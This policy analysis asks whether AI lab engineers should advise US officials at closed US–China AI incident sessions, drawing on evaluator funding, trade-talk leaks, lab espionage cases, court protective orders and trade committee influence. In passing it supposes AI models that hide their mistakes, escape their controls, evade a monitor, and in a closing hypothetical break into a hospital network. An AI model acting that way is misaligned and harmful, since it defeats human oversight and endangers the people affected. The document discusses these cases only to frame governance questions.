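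Britain's experience suggests that government staff can keep up if they have money and access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing advanced models before release. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several flaws that the institute found. The companies' engineers had apparently missed these flaws or not yet fixed them. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, and that it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

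The same safety reports list no flaws found by the American center, which has far less money.

| | CAISSI (United States) | AI Security Institute (Britain) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | About $15 million in 2026, including part of a loan | £66 million, or about $88 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British total | More than 100 technical staff, plus others |
| Legal power to demand models | None | None |
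| Flaws listed in the reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several in each |

The figures for British funding and technical staff come from the institute itself, AISI, and the staff comparison comes from Transformer. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one because it leaves out the loan.

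The think tank IFP estimates that each technical employee would cost CAISSI about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that price, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing power. That matters because cheap tests can make a model look safer than it is. British evaluators warned in July 2026 that the most informative tests may be expensive (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

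Pay is another obstacle. IFP based its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and says senior researchers would need more. The government can pay some specialists above that limit. The British institute also pays less than private companies but still attracts leading researchers, so a delegation might not have to match a lab's salaries to get good advice. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Trump administration's agenda, also blames slow hiring rules.

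**Access to new models** is less certain. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access resumed after 17 days. An evaluator who got access to a model 17 days after its release might be of little use at a session about it.

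American officials may have an advantage here. Under an executive order Trump signed in June 2026, the government can ask labs in a voluntary program for up to 30 days with their most capable models before the labs' selected partners receive them. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The White House finalized a testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so it is hard to tell how much the evaluators see or whether their findings would reach the Treasury officials who lead the talks with China.

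CAISI's staff also face political pressure. In April the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Curi and Caputo reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The center still had no permanent head in November. In June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that officials had ordered the center to stop publishing its test results.

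By October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the US AI testing agency to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). This might help a delegation get their advice quickly. But critics told the Associated Press that the agency's findings could be softened to please the tech industry, which would defeat the purpose of keeping company staff off the delegation.

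Even a well-funded evaluator cannot know everything a lab knows. Its testing may show that a model hides its mistakes, but not necessarily which training decision caused this or what the lab's internal logs recorded. Evaluators who have tested ten companies' models may still be better judges of a proposed test than an engineer who has worked on only one company's. But if Chinese officials ask why a particular model escaped its controls, the explanation has to start with information from the lab.

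The lab can give that explanation before the session. Its engineer would brief American officials, government evaluators would check the account against the logs and their own tests, and the US government would decide what to tell China. If Chinese officials asked something unexpected, the delegation could promise a written answer. A written answer would be too slow if the model were still loose on a Chinese network, but the two countries' technical teams could handle that emergency through the incident channel without waiting for a delegation to meet.

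A delegation without company staff needs government experts who can notice when a lab's explanation leaves out an embarrassing fact. IFP estimates that a fully equipped CAISSI would cost up to $84 million a year. The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million. On that budget, a delegation without company staff might still depend on a company's explanation that nobody in the government could check.

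## Whether secrets reach employers, rivals or the other government

Officials who want a lab's help usually have to tell its engineer something about the talks. The engineer might leak that information on purpose, or a spy might steal it from the engineer or the lab. Because people can't deliberately forget useful information, the engineer might also use it at work without meaning to.

Clearances and nondisclosure agreements mainly discourage deliberate leaks. Two trade negotiations provide some evidence of how well they work. In both, the US government showed companies parts of drafts that it kept secret from the public, and whole chapters leaked.

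### The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement

Eleven delegations, including one for the European Union and its 27 member states, began negotiating the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) in June 2008. The agreement covered copyright and trademark enforcement, with one chapter on internet piracy. USTR, the trade representative's office, wanted advice on that chapter from technology companies as well as its usual industry committees.

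In August and September 2009, USTR showed its proposal to 32 outsiders who had signed nondisclosure agreements. Most represented companies, including eBay, Intel, Dell, Verizon and News Corporation, and a few came from public interest groups. Ten members of the industry committees also received the text. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a group that campaigns on intellectual property, asked for the names. USTR refused at first, saying that releasing them would harm national security, KEI (2009) reported. It released them four weeks after the group filed a Freedom of Information Act request.

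The signers promised to protect classified information, which the agreement defined to include negotiating texts that governments exchange in confidence. KEI found that not all of them needed security clearances. Sherwin Siy of the public interest group Public Knowledge said he read one section in a room with USTR's negotiators and left about an hour later without a copy. Officials urged him to keep his notes secure and to discuss the substance only with people who USTR confirmed had also seen the text.

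The first two leaked documents were European. On September 30, 2009, the European Commission sent member states a memo on the internet chapter. According to KEI, the memo drew on a USTR briefing. It had leaked by the time negotiators met in Seoul in early November, and the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net reproduces it in *ACTA Draft Internet Chapter*. A second Commission paper, with detailed comments on the American proposal, leaked the same month, as Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2009) reported in *EU ACTA Analysis Leaks*.

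The internet chapter of the draft Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) leaked in February 2010, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *ACTA Internet Document Leaked, New EU Transparency Call* (2010). *The Consolidated Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement Leaks* (Geist, 2010) reports that the full mid-January text was public by March 23. The governments formally published a draft on April 21, amid what the American Society of International Law calls "deteriorating confidentiality".

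Another draft leaked in July, just after officials put it in a secret reading room for the European Parliament, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Alleged New ACTA Draft Text Leaked* (2010). The timing suggests a leak from the Parliament, but all eleven delegations presumably had the draft too. None of these reports identifies the source of any leak.

Company advisers are unlikely sources for the two Commission papers. The people who signed nondisclosure agreements had seen only the American proposal for one chapter. USTR told KEI that it showed papers exchanged with foreign governments only to cleared members of its advisory committees, so the full text that leaked in March probably did not come from someone who had signed an agreement. A committee member or an official from any of the 37 countries involved could have leaked it.

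Under the notice on the cover of the January draft, readers had to keep it in a locked or secured place but could send it by unclassified email and discuss it over unsecured phone lines. The pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2010), in *An ACTA of insecurity*, took this as proof that officials weren't serious about secrecy. But stricter handling would have been hard to arrange in 37 capitals. And however carefully USTR watched its company advisers, their agreements didn't bind the staff of other negotiating parties, such as clerks in Brussels.

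### The Trans-Pacific Partnership

The Trans-Pacific Partnership was a planned trade agreement between the United States and 11 other Pacific countries. By late 2013, more than 375 industry executives sat on the U.S. Trade Representative's advisory committees, according to *Spotlight on Trade Talks After WikiLeaks Disclosure* (2013). People familiar with the system said some cleared advisers might get more access to draft texts than others.

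On November 13, 2013, WikiLeaks released a full draft of the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) chapter on intellectual property. The draft identified which countries supported which terms, according to Public Citizen's *Leaked Documents Reveal Obama Administration Push for Internet Freedom Limits*. In its announcement, reproduced in Scoop's *Secret Trans-Pacific Partnership Agreement (TPP) IP Chapter* (2013), WikiLeaks complained that large companies such as Chevron and Walmart had privileged access to crucial sections. WikiLeaks later released a report on the environment chapter that negotiators had discussed in Salt Lake City that November, according to *WikiLeaks and the Release of the Secret TPP Environment Report*. WikiLeaks did not name its source for either document.

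Most of what leaked from the two negotiations was new to the public but not to the governments at the table, because the drafts recorded positions they had already shown each other. An exception was the Commission's comments on the American proposal, from which US negotiators could have learned what European officials thought in private. Both negotiations still produced a finished text, ACTA in 2010 and TPP in 2015.

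If the record of a closed US–China session leaked, Beijing would learn nothing new about what the Americans said, because its own officials had heard it. The leak could still embarrass both governments and make them less candid at the next session. A leak from the American preparatory briefing could be much more damaging, because Chinese officials might learn, for example, that Washington would accept a 72-hour reporting deadline if they rejected a 48-hour one.

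### Why known leaks do not give a leak rate

Dividing the number of known leaks by the number of people with access does not reliably measure how often company staff disclose secrets, because it counts only leaks that became public, and company staff have little reason to leak publicly. An eBay lawyer who wanted to help eBay would have told a manager privately, since publishing the draft would also have informed eBay's competitors. Opponents of the agreements, and officials who sympathized with them, had the most to gain from publication.

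The number of people with access is also unknown. KEI's list covers 42 outsiders in one country who saw one chapter. Nobody has published a similar list of the officials, translators, legislators and assistants who handled the drafts elsewhere. A single person can leak an entire agreement, so five leaked documents might have come from five people or from just one.

Even if all 42 people on the ACTA list kept every promise, which is a generous assumption, that would be weak evidence about the next group. If each person had a 7 percent chance of leaking, independently of the others, a group of 42 would still have no leaks about one time in twenty. A clean record therefore could not comfortably rule out a 7 percent rate, and at that rate a delegation with four company engineers would have about a one in four chance of at least one leak. The true rate may be far lower, but the ACTA list is too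 short to show it.

Officials are more likely to catch a leaker in a small delegation. If only six Americans attended the briefing on the 72-hour deadline and a newspaper reported the deadline the next day, investigators would have six people to question. This should deter an engineer from calling a reporter more than from quietly telling the lab's head of research.

### Theft from AI labs

A spy can get an adviser's information even if the adviser keeps every confidentiality promise. Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

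Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Security cameras had recorded him on several dates near a room where he had no authority to attend meetings. A judge at first ordered him held without bail as a flight risk (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). He was out on bond by November 25, and his lawyer looked forward to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

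The charge against Alfozan is unproven, and it does not involve spying for a foreign government. OpenAI found that the device's contents were encrypted, so it is not publicly known what the device recorded or whether anyone else received the data.

The complaint says that people often used the room to discuss confidential matters, including OpenAI's "government engagements". The device appeared two days after Washington and Beijing announced their channel for AI incidents. There is no evidence that anyone discussed the channel there. But if a lab's executives met in such a room to decide what to tell the Treasury, a recording could reveal the American position without anyone breaking a nondisclosure agreement. The clearance rules might not prevent this, because much of the conversation would be unclassified.

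Prosecutors also say that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The names of engineers on a delegation are therefore worth keeping confidential too, because a foreign intelligence service that knew an engineer would attend could try to read her messages or befriend her before she left.

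Five people told AsiaOne that OpenAI employees had been raising security concerns since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one place, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The volume of code may once have protected it, but AI agents can now search that much material. Some employees concluded from talking to managers and the board that keeping up with competitors mattered more to the company than security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

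OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show that its program is working. It keeps much of its most sensitive work separate, under strict controls, and says that the shared code does not include its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. One person told AsiaOne that in August the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. The critics spoke mostly about past practice, and several were anonymous, so their account is weak evidence of how easily someone could steal information from OpenAI now.

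The labs have hired intelligence veterans as part of the same effort. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, who used to run the National Security Agency, and Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA, as Constantin reports. Some of the veterans Anthropic has hired watch for risks among its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

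These measures make it harder to plant a microphone or copy a file. They don't stop an engineer from telling a colleague what she heard in New York, because both of them are allowed to be in the building. A lab's security team, trying to protect the engineer from spies, could make this problem worse by questioning her about the session. The delegation should tell the team in advance which questions it may ask.

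### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google software engineer, took thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

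The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts in August. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". But he let the trade secret convictions stand.

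Each of those convictions carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

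The Ding case shows how far a punishment can fall below the statutory maximum, even when prosecutors have thousands of copied pages to show a jury, although one defendant's sentence is a poor guide to what the next will get. Ding joined Google in May 2019, and prosecutors said he began taking files about three years later. They did not indict him until March 2024.

An engineer who told a Chinese official about a competitor's security design at a closed session would be easier to connect to the Chinese government than Ding was, because the official works for it. Proving what she said would be harder, as the evidence would probably be the memories and notes of the people in the room, and the American government might not want to discuss the session in open court.

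### How courts decide who may see a rival's secrets

An adviser can use what she learns on a delegation to help her employer without disclosing it to anyone. Suppose a Chinese official tells an American engineer that a lab's monitoring system missed a runaway model because the monitor and the model had learned from the same data. Six weeks later, the engineer's team at her company has to choose training data for a monitor, and she recommends keeping it separate from the model's. She may believe she would have recommended this anyway, but neither she nor anyone else can check.

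American judges have dealt with this problem for decades. When one company sues another, each can demand the other's confidential documents, which may include designs for unreleased products. The judge normally issues a protective order, which limits who can read the documents and bans using them outside the lawsuit. But readers will still remember what they read, so judges also consider each reader's job.

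The leading case is *U.S. Steel Corp. v. United States* (1984). U.S. Steel was challenging a government decision on imported steel, and the case file included other companies' confidential information. The trade court had kept the file from U.S. Steel's in-house lawyers because it thought they were more likely than outside lawyers to reveal this information by accident. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected this blanket rule, reasoning that in-house lawyers have the same professional duties as outside ones, and that an outside lawyer who has advised a company for years may be just as close to its managers.

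The appeals court told judges to look at each lawyer's actual work. The danger comes from "competitive decision-making", which means advising on or taking part in company decisions, such as pricing or product design, that similar information about a competitor could influence. An in-house lawyer who only handles U.S. Steel's lawsuits could see a rival's costs, but one who helps set the price of sheet steel should not.

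In 1992 another appeals court applied this reasoning in *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec*. Brown Bag's in-house lawyer wanted to see Symantec's trade secrets but also advised his employer on contracts, marketing and staff. The court thought that seeing the secrets would put him in an impossible position, because he would have to keep refusing to give advice to avoid revealing them. It approved an arrangement in which an independent consultant examined the secrets for Brown Bag.

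The test produces a fairly clear order among the people a delegation might bring.

| Person | What the person does for the lab | Likely result under the test |
|---|---|---|
| Outside lawyer | Argues its lawsuits | Access |
| In-house lawyer | Advises on contracts and product launches | Probably no access |
| Engineer | Designs its models | No access |
| Former engineer, now a professor | Nothing, and owns no AI stock | Possibly access |

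The engineer has the weakest case because product design is one of the court's examples. Her honesty makes little difference and her clearance doesn't answer the objection, because the court was concerned with accidental use of secrets, and an engineer with a perfect security record makes as many design decisions as a careless one. She would have a better case if she only ran published tests on finished models and had no say in how the lab trained the next one.

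For a former employee, the main concern is future work for the company. The US International Trade Commission, which gives lawyers and their experts access to confidential business data in import cases, asks about a person's likely future work for a company as well as past and present work. An engineer who left the lab in June but has agreed to return in March could still influence its next model. The Northern California federal court's model protective order for patent cases is stricter. It bars past employees of the parties and of their competitors from serving as experts with access to the most sensitive material, though the judge can change these terms for a particular case.

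A former engineer still has to protect her old lab's trade secrets, which also makes her a weaker adviser in a way the table doesn't show.

Two differences between a delegation and a lawsuit suggest that officials should be stricter than judges about who hears a company's secrets. A company being sued needs someone on its side to read the evidence, so judges accept some risk to give it a fair trial. No lab has a similar right to attend a session with China. The owner of a secret in a lawsuit also knows who wants to read it and can object beforehand, but a lab whose accident comes up at a closed session may never learn that a competitor's engineer was listening.

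The argument for leniency is that a delegation may have no good substitute for a lab engineer, whereas a company in a patent case can usually hire a professor who understands the product. Officials would then have to decide how much of the session the engineer needs to hear. One option, similar to the use of a consultant in Brown Bag, is to let a government evaluator hear everything and put narrower questions to the engineer.

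Judges have adopted these rules without knowing how often accidental use happens. The International Trade Commission has published summaries of breaches of its protective orders since 1991, and they typically describe paperwork mistakes, such as a law firm failing to black out a confidential figure in a public filing. The summaries can't show how common accidental use is, because a lawyer who suggests a price based on a half-remembered number leaves no document for anyone to find.

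### Restrictions on later work

Judges can also let someone see a secret but limit what that person does afterwards. They do this most often with patent lawyers. A company can usually amend a patent application while the patent office is considering it. If its lawyer has seen a competitor's unreleased product, the lawyer might reword the application to cover that product, perhaps without realizing where the idea came from.

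A "prosecution bar" keeps a lawyer who has seen an opponent's confidential information in a lawsuit from working on related patent applications for a time. In *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), several companies had sued the bank over patents on managing customers' deposits. Their lead lawyer also handled their patent applications, and the trial court had exempted him from the bar. The Federal Circuit told the trial court to reconsider the exemption and explained how to decide it.

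Under that decision, the side that wants a bar has to show that the information that triggers it, the work it prohibits, how long it lasts and the subjects it covers all fit the risk. Ordinary financial records would not normally justify a bar, but plans for an unreleased product might. A lawyer can get an exemption if their patent work is unlikely to involve competitive decisions on the subject of the lawsuit, and if losing the lawyer would hurt the client more than accidental use of the information would hurt the other side. A lawyer who only passes on paperwork to the patent office has a better chance of an exemption than one who writes the applications.

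A delegation could draft a similar restriction for its engineer. If she heard why a Chinese lab's monitoring system failed, she could stay off her own lab's monitoring team but keep working on speech recognition. If all she heard was that both governments wanted a 48-hour deadline, she might only have to stay out of decisions about incident reporting until the deadline became public.

The length of the bar should depend on how quickly the information loses its value. The bar in Northern California's model order lasts until two years after the lawsuit ends, which suits patents because applications can take years. AI methods go out of date faster, so six months or a year might be enough for a particular method. A Chinese official's account of a basic weakness in how labs monitor their models could stay useful for longer.

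The lab may want the restriction for its own protection. If it released a monitoring system like the one its engineer had heard about, a competitor could accuse it of using stolen ideas. The lab would have a much better defense if it could show that the engineer had no involvement in the project.

The restriction is harder to enforce on engineers than on patent lawyers, whose names appear on the papers they file, because an engineer can influence a design in a five-minute conversation. The Treasury could ask the lab to block the engineer's access to the relevant code and documents until the restriction ended, and to keep a log that an outside auditor could inspect. This might take some reorganization at a lab that stored most of its code in one place. Even with these controls, the engineer could discourage a colleague from a plan she knew had failed in China, even without saying anything.

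## Whether company advisers shift a government's position

An engineer who never repeats anything from a session can still change what American officials say in it. Suppose the officials plan to offer China a 24-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents, but offer 72 hours after talking to the engineer. If no lab can confirm an incident in a day, her advice kept them from making a promise nobody could keep. But if her lab could do it by hiring a night shift, the longer deadline saves her employer money and may delay a warning to a hospital under attack by two days. The American position changes by the same amount in either case, so the change does not by itself show whose interests her advice served.

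Much of the evidence on this comes from the US trade committees, where companies openly argue for themselves.

### What advisers told GAO in 2002

GAO's *International Trade* (2002) surveyed 720 of the 735 people then on the committees and received 515 usable replies, a response rate of 72 percent. The rate was 78 percent on the technical committees for industry and agriculture but 55 and 57 percent on the two more senior tiers, so GAO did not treat the answers as representative of all members. GAO also interviewed 168 people, including negotiators and committee chairs.

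Among advisers who responded to the survey, 85 percent were satisfied with the knowledge of the officials who briefed them and 70 percent with their chance to give advice at meetings, but only 39 percent were satisfied with the government's response to that advice. Officials are supposed to tell committees about significant departures from the committees' advice, but 41 percent of respondents said this happened less than half the time.

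These results would be surprising if companies dictated trade policy. But satisfaction is a poor measure of influence, because advisers who win most of their arguments may still be unhappy about the ones they lose.

Consultation often came too late to affect the main decisions. Several committee members said negotiators tended to arrive with a finished text and ask, "Here is the agreement, what do you think?" The Clinton administration announced trade talks with Singapore without consulting the committees first. It also did not formally consult the most senior committee before completing an agreement with Jordan, the first US trade agreement to include labor and environmental provisions in its text. That committee did not meet for more than 16 months around that time.

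GAO found clearer signs of influence on details. During talks with Chile, eight to ten members of one industry committee, mostly lawyers, read the draft agreement line by line in a Commerce Department reading room. They suggested many changes to USTR, which American negotiators then presented to the Chileans. In another case, USTR did not tell a committee about an effort to reduce tariffs in central and eastern Europe, and the final package left out that committee's industry.

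Officials can also guess wrong about what an industry wants. One committee chair said a negotiator who had not been meeting with the committee proposed phasing out the tariff on the industry's product as slowly as possible. Many American producers had started importing it themselves and wanted the tariff gone sooner.

Of the 27 USTR negotiators GAO interviewed, 18 said they had received useful advice from the committees. Seven preferred to get advice elsewhere, partly because the committees were too broad or too slow for their work. These accounts make it hard to believe that the advice had no effect, but they come from people who took part, and GAO did not examine whether the changes to the Chile text benefited anyone besides the lawyers' employers and clients.

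### Who had the seats

GAO compared each industry's share of committee members with its share of US exports in 2000. The two often differed widely.

| Industry | Share of US exports | Share of members |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 28.1% | 13.6% |
| Electronics and instruments | 18.3% | 3.7% |
| Agriculture | 2.7% | 25.6% |
| Footwear and leather | 0.2% | 3.0% |

GAO did not argue that the shares should match. Farmers, for example, had good reason to want many seats because they exported 40 percent of their output and faced high trade barriers. But officials said the numbers mostly reflected who had wanted to join, not a plan for balanced advice.

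Committees also had only about 49 percent of the members their charters allowed, and just over half of those members attended a typical meeting. At those rates, a committee with room for 50 people would have had about 25 members, with perhaps 13 attending. A company that attended every meeting could therefore have a much larger part in the discussion than it would if every seat were filled.

Unions and environmental groups had a few seats, mainly on the more senior committees, which met less often. Six of the 33 members of the top committee came from outside business. The full labor committee did not meet between 1994 and 2002, although its steering committee did. None of the labor advisers who answered the survey was satisfied with the government's response to the committee's advice. More than 60 percent of all respondents opposed adding more nonbusiness members to their own committees.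 Some feared that industry members would stop speaking freely.

Shaffer and Brenner, who ran the Center for Policy Analysis on Trade and Health (CPATH), accused commercial interests of the "illegal capture" of the industry committees in *Response to Federal Register Request for Comments* (2014). CPATH had already sued over the committees' lack of public health members. Business still held most of the seats in 2023, according to a count by Senator Warren's office.

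The share of seats that companies hold on an advisory committee affects which objections officials hear. If every member works for a company that sells medicines, none has a strong reason to mention that longer patents would raise prices for hospitals. A large share does not prove that companies control the government's position, because the committees only advise and the government can ignore them.

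### The lawsuits over balance

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view they represent. In a case that began in 1999, environmental groups argued that two committees on forest products broke this rule because their members all came from industry. A federal court in Washington state agreed and told the government to try to appoint at least one environmental representative to each. The government appealed but later withdrew, and by 2002 both committees had an environmental member and were reportedly working well.

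The chemicals committee was harder to change. The government settled a similar lawsuit in 2001 by promising to look for an environmental member. Several industry members then sued to keep environmentalists off the committee, but a judge ruled that they had no standing to challenge such an appointment. An interim environmental representative attended eight of the next nine meetings and then declined to continue. When GAO reported in September 2002, the committee had not met since March.

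CPATH and other health groups brought a broader case, asking for public health representatives on six committees, and lost. Smith (2008) wrote for a federal appeals court in *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade* that neither the balance rule nor the Trade Act gave judges a standard to apply. The court held that which viewpoints belonged on a trade committee was a political choice for Congress and the executive branch. Other appeals courts had allowed such claims about committees set up under different laws, and Smith called the new ruling narrow.

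The court's territory includes California, where a local court would be unlikely to hear a small AI developer's complaint that the digital trade committee had too many people from large labs. The developer would probably have to persuade Congress or USTR instead.

### The ban on lobbyists

In 2010 President Obama tried to reduce corporate influence by telling agencies to stop appointing federally registered lobbyists to advisory committees, which changed who could speak for a company. Six lobbyists sued, including five who had served on industry trade committees.

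The ban depended on a rather arbitrary threshold for registering as a lobbyist. People who lobbied for a client generally had to register only if lobbying took up at least 20 percent of their work time for that client. A manager who spent 15 percent of her time lobbying could keep her committee seat, while a colleague at the same company who spent 25 percent had to leave.

The District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed *Autor et al v. Blank et al* in 2012. It found that the lobbyists had not shown that a committee seat was a valuable benefit to them personally, or that the ban punished them for petitioning the government. An appeals court reversed the dismissal in *Autor v. Pritzker* in January 2014 and told the lower court to weigh the government's reasons for the ban against the lobbyists' constitutional rights. Tatel (2014) wrote in that decision that the industry committees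 "exist for the very purpose of reflecting the viewpoints of private industry", and noted that the aerospace committee naturally included Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

The lower court never did so. The administration narrowed the ban to lobbyists who serve in an individual capacity, and the two sides ended the case, according to Justia's *Autor v. Pritzker* (2016), a summary of a later ruling that denied the lobbyists their legal fees. Like conflict-of-interest law, the narrower ban does not cover advisers who openly represent a company.

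Tatel's point is also the best reply to people who treat any sign of company influence as a scandal. Congress created the committees partly because businesses had complained about their limited role in earlier negotiations, and it wanted negotiators to hear from them. An adviser who persuades the government to change its position has done what the law intended. But Congress also wanted the committees to be representative, and lawful advice can still be bad for everyone not represented on them.

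### Why influence is hard to measure

Counting adopted recommendations can overstate a committee's influence. If a government adopts eight of a committee's ten recommendations, but officials had already planned to do seven of those eight, the committee changed only one decision.

The problem gets worse when officials choose advisers who agree with them. USTR's "America First" criterion for new members could have this effect. A committee selected that way might agree with the government on almost every issue without having changed its position.

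Comparing companies that have seats with those that don't can produce the opposite error. A USTR negotiator told GAO that one major telecommunications company had stayed off the committees because it could reach USTR in other ways. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Sector and Other Stakeholders in Trade* lists several such routes, including lobbying Congress, testifying at hearings and sending comments to agencies. A study that counted that company as an outsider would underestimate companies' access.

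A better test would study companies that lost their seats for reasons unrelated to the policy under discussion. Obama's ban on lobbyists came fairly close to meeting that condition. A researcher could compare what industries got from trade agreements before and after the ban, depending on whether they lost many or few lobbyists from their committees. But companies could send another employee with the same instructions, so finding no difference would not prove that the seats were worthless.

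**Secret advice.** To trace a committee's influence, an outsider would also have to know what it recommended. Intellectual Property Watch, a news organization, asked USTR in 2012 for its messages with advisers about the Trans-Pacific Partnership, and sued the following year. USTR found about 700 pages of emails, and withheld some emails entirely and others in part.

The news organization won an important point in 2015, when the judge ruled that the advisers' messages were not internal government documents. But it lost most of what it wanted. In 2018, in *Intellectual Property Watch et al v. United States Trade Representative*, Ramos allowed USTR to withhold the remaining messages because the Trade Act protects advice and information submitted in confidence. The advisers had been told in their security briefings that their communications with USTR were confidential.

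USTR or committee members had sent 44 of the withheld messages to people in the private sector who were not on the committees, so some outsiders had seen part of a discussion that a journalist could not see. The agreement's chief American negotiator told the court that advisers had commented on everything from the wording of drafts to overall policy. The withheld messages would therefore be very useful for studying advisers' influence.

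Campaigners on both sides have used released emails to accuse USTR of being too close to their opponents. Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that USTR staff had asked technology industry groups for position papers shortly after meeting foreign officials, and had used the papers to push against other countries' digital regulations. Public Citizen requested more records in July 2025 and sued in February 2026 because USTR had not produced any.

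The business lobby made the opposite accusation after USTR withdrew support for some digital trade proposals in October 2023. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *USTR Visitors Logs January 2023* says that Lori Wallach, a longtime critic of US trade agreements, emailed the trade representative a plan for changing digital trade rules in January 2023. Inside U.S. Trade's *Chamber* reports that the Chamber saw a "privileged relationship" between USTR and three progressive groups.

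An official may ask for a paper because she already agrees with its writer, so the emails are stronger evidence of contact than of persuasion. Companies held most of the seats on the industry committees in 2023 when USTR abandoned rules that the Chamber supported, so holding those seats did not guarantee the policy.

The government could learn more about its advisers' influence than any outsider can. Most committee advice in 2002 was oral, and GAO found that many USTR policy papers did not mention whether anyone had sought or used it. Before asking the labs about an incident deadline, a delegation could write down the deadline it planned to propose, then record any change and the reason for it. An inspector who had not attended the talks could later see whether one lab's engineer had argued for most of the changes and whether most of them saved that lab money.

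### Favoring an industry and favoring one company

Like the rival telephone companies, competing labs are a poor check on advice that suits them both. If two labs would rather have 72 hours than 24 to report an incident, neither will object to the longer deadline. Officials who want that advice challenged need to ask someone who would benefit from an earlier warning, such as a hospital or a power company.

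A rule can also look neutral because all the large companies accept it. Suppose an agreement required every lab to keep an incident team on duty day and night, at a cost of $15 million a year. That would be 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a lab that takes in $15 billion, but half for a startup that takes in $30 million. Five large labs could honestly tell the Treasury that the requirement was reasonable, and the officials might not realize that it would put the startup out of business.

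At the Wassenaar talks, support from outside the security industry gave officials some reason to think the exemptions would help more than one industry. An engineer who is the only outside expert on a delegation cannot offer that reassurance, even if her advice is sound.

### The White House's confidential AI framework

The White House's unpublished framework for voluntary reviews of new AI models raised the same concern about small developers in 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration previewed the finished document to a selected group of technology companies in August. Citing Semafor, she adds that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of those conversations.

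In September more than 25 organizations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy strengthened the position of the largest labs while everyone else had to work without knowing the rules.

A preview of a finished document is weak evidence that the companies shaped it, though they may have contributed earlier. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret*, reported on August 5 that the White House was working with companies on confidential safety measures, while lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" approach to AI. This collaboration does not establish that any company's idea ended up in the framework.

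Even if the companies had no influence over the framework, those that saw it could schedule product launches around the length of a review, while smaller competitors would have to guess. Open-source developers arguably need the information even more, because they cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it, whereas a lab that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off if the government objects.

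The government has a good reason to keep its test questions secret, since models could otherwise learn the answers. It may also have briefed the companies whose models were most likely to need a review. But neither of these seems to justify hiding from a small developer which models the process covers or how long a review takes.

The trade committees are more open about who gives advice. In 2014 anyone could look up which companies sat on the aerospace committee, so a competitor of Boeing knew whose advice might harm it. A developer left out of the August briefings had less information and, not having read the rule, could not object to it.

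## An AI lab engineer at a closed US–China session, worked through

This case is hypothetical. In March 2027, Chinese officials tell the US Treasury that a model from lab B, an American company, broke into a Hangzhou hospital's network. They send a 40-page computer log and ask for a closed session in three weeks. They want to know whether a person directed the model and whether it could happen again.

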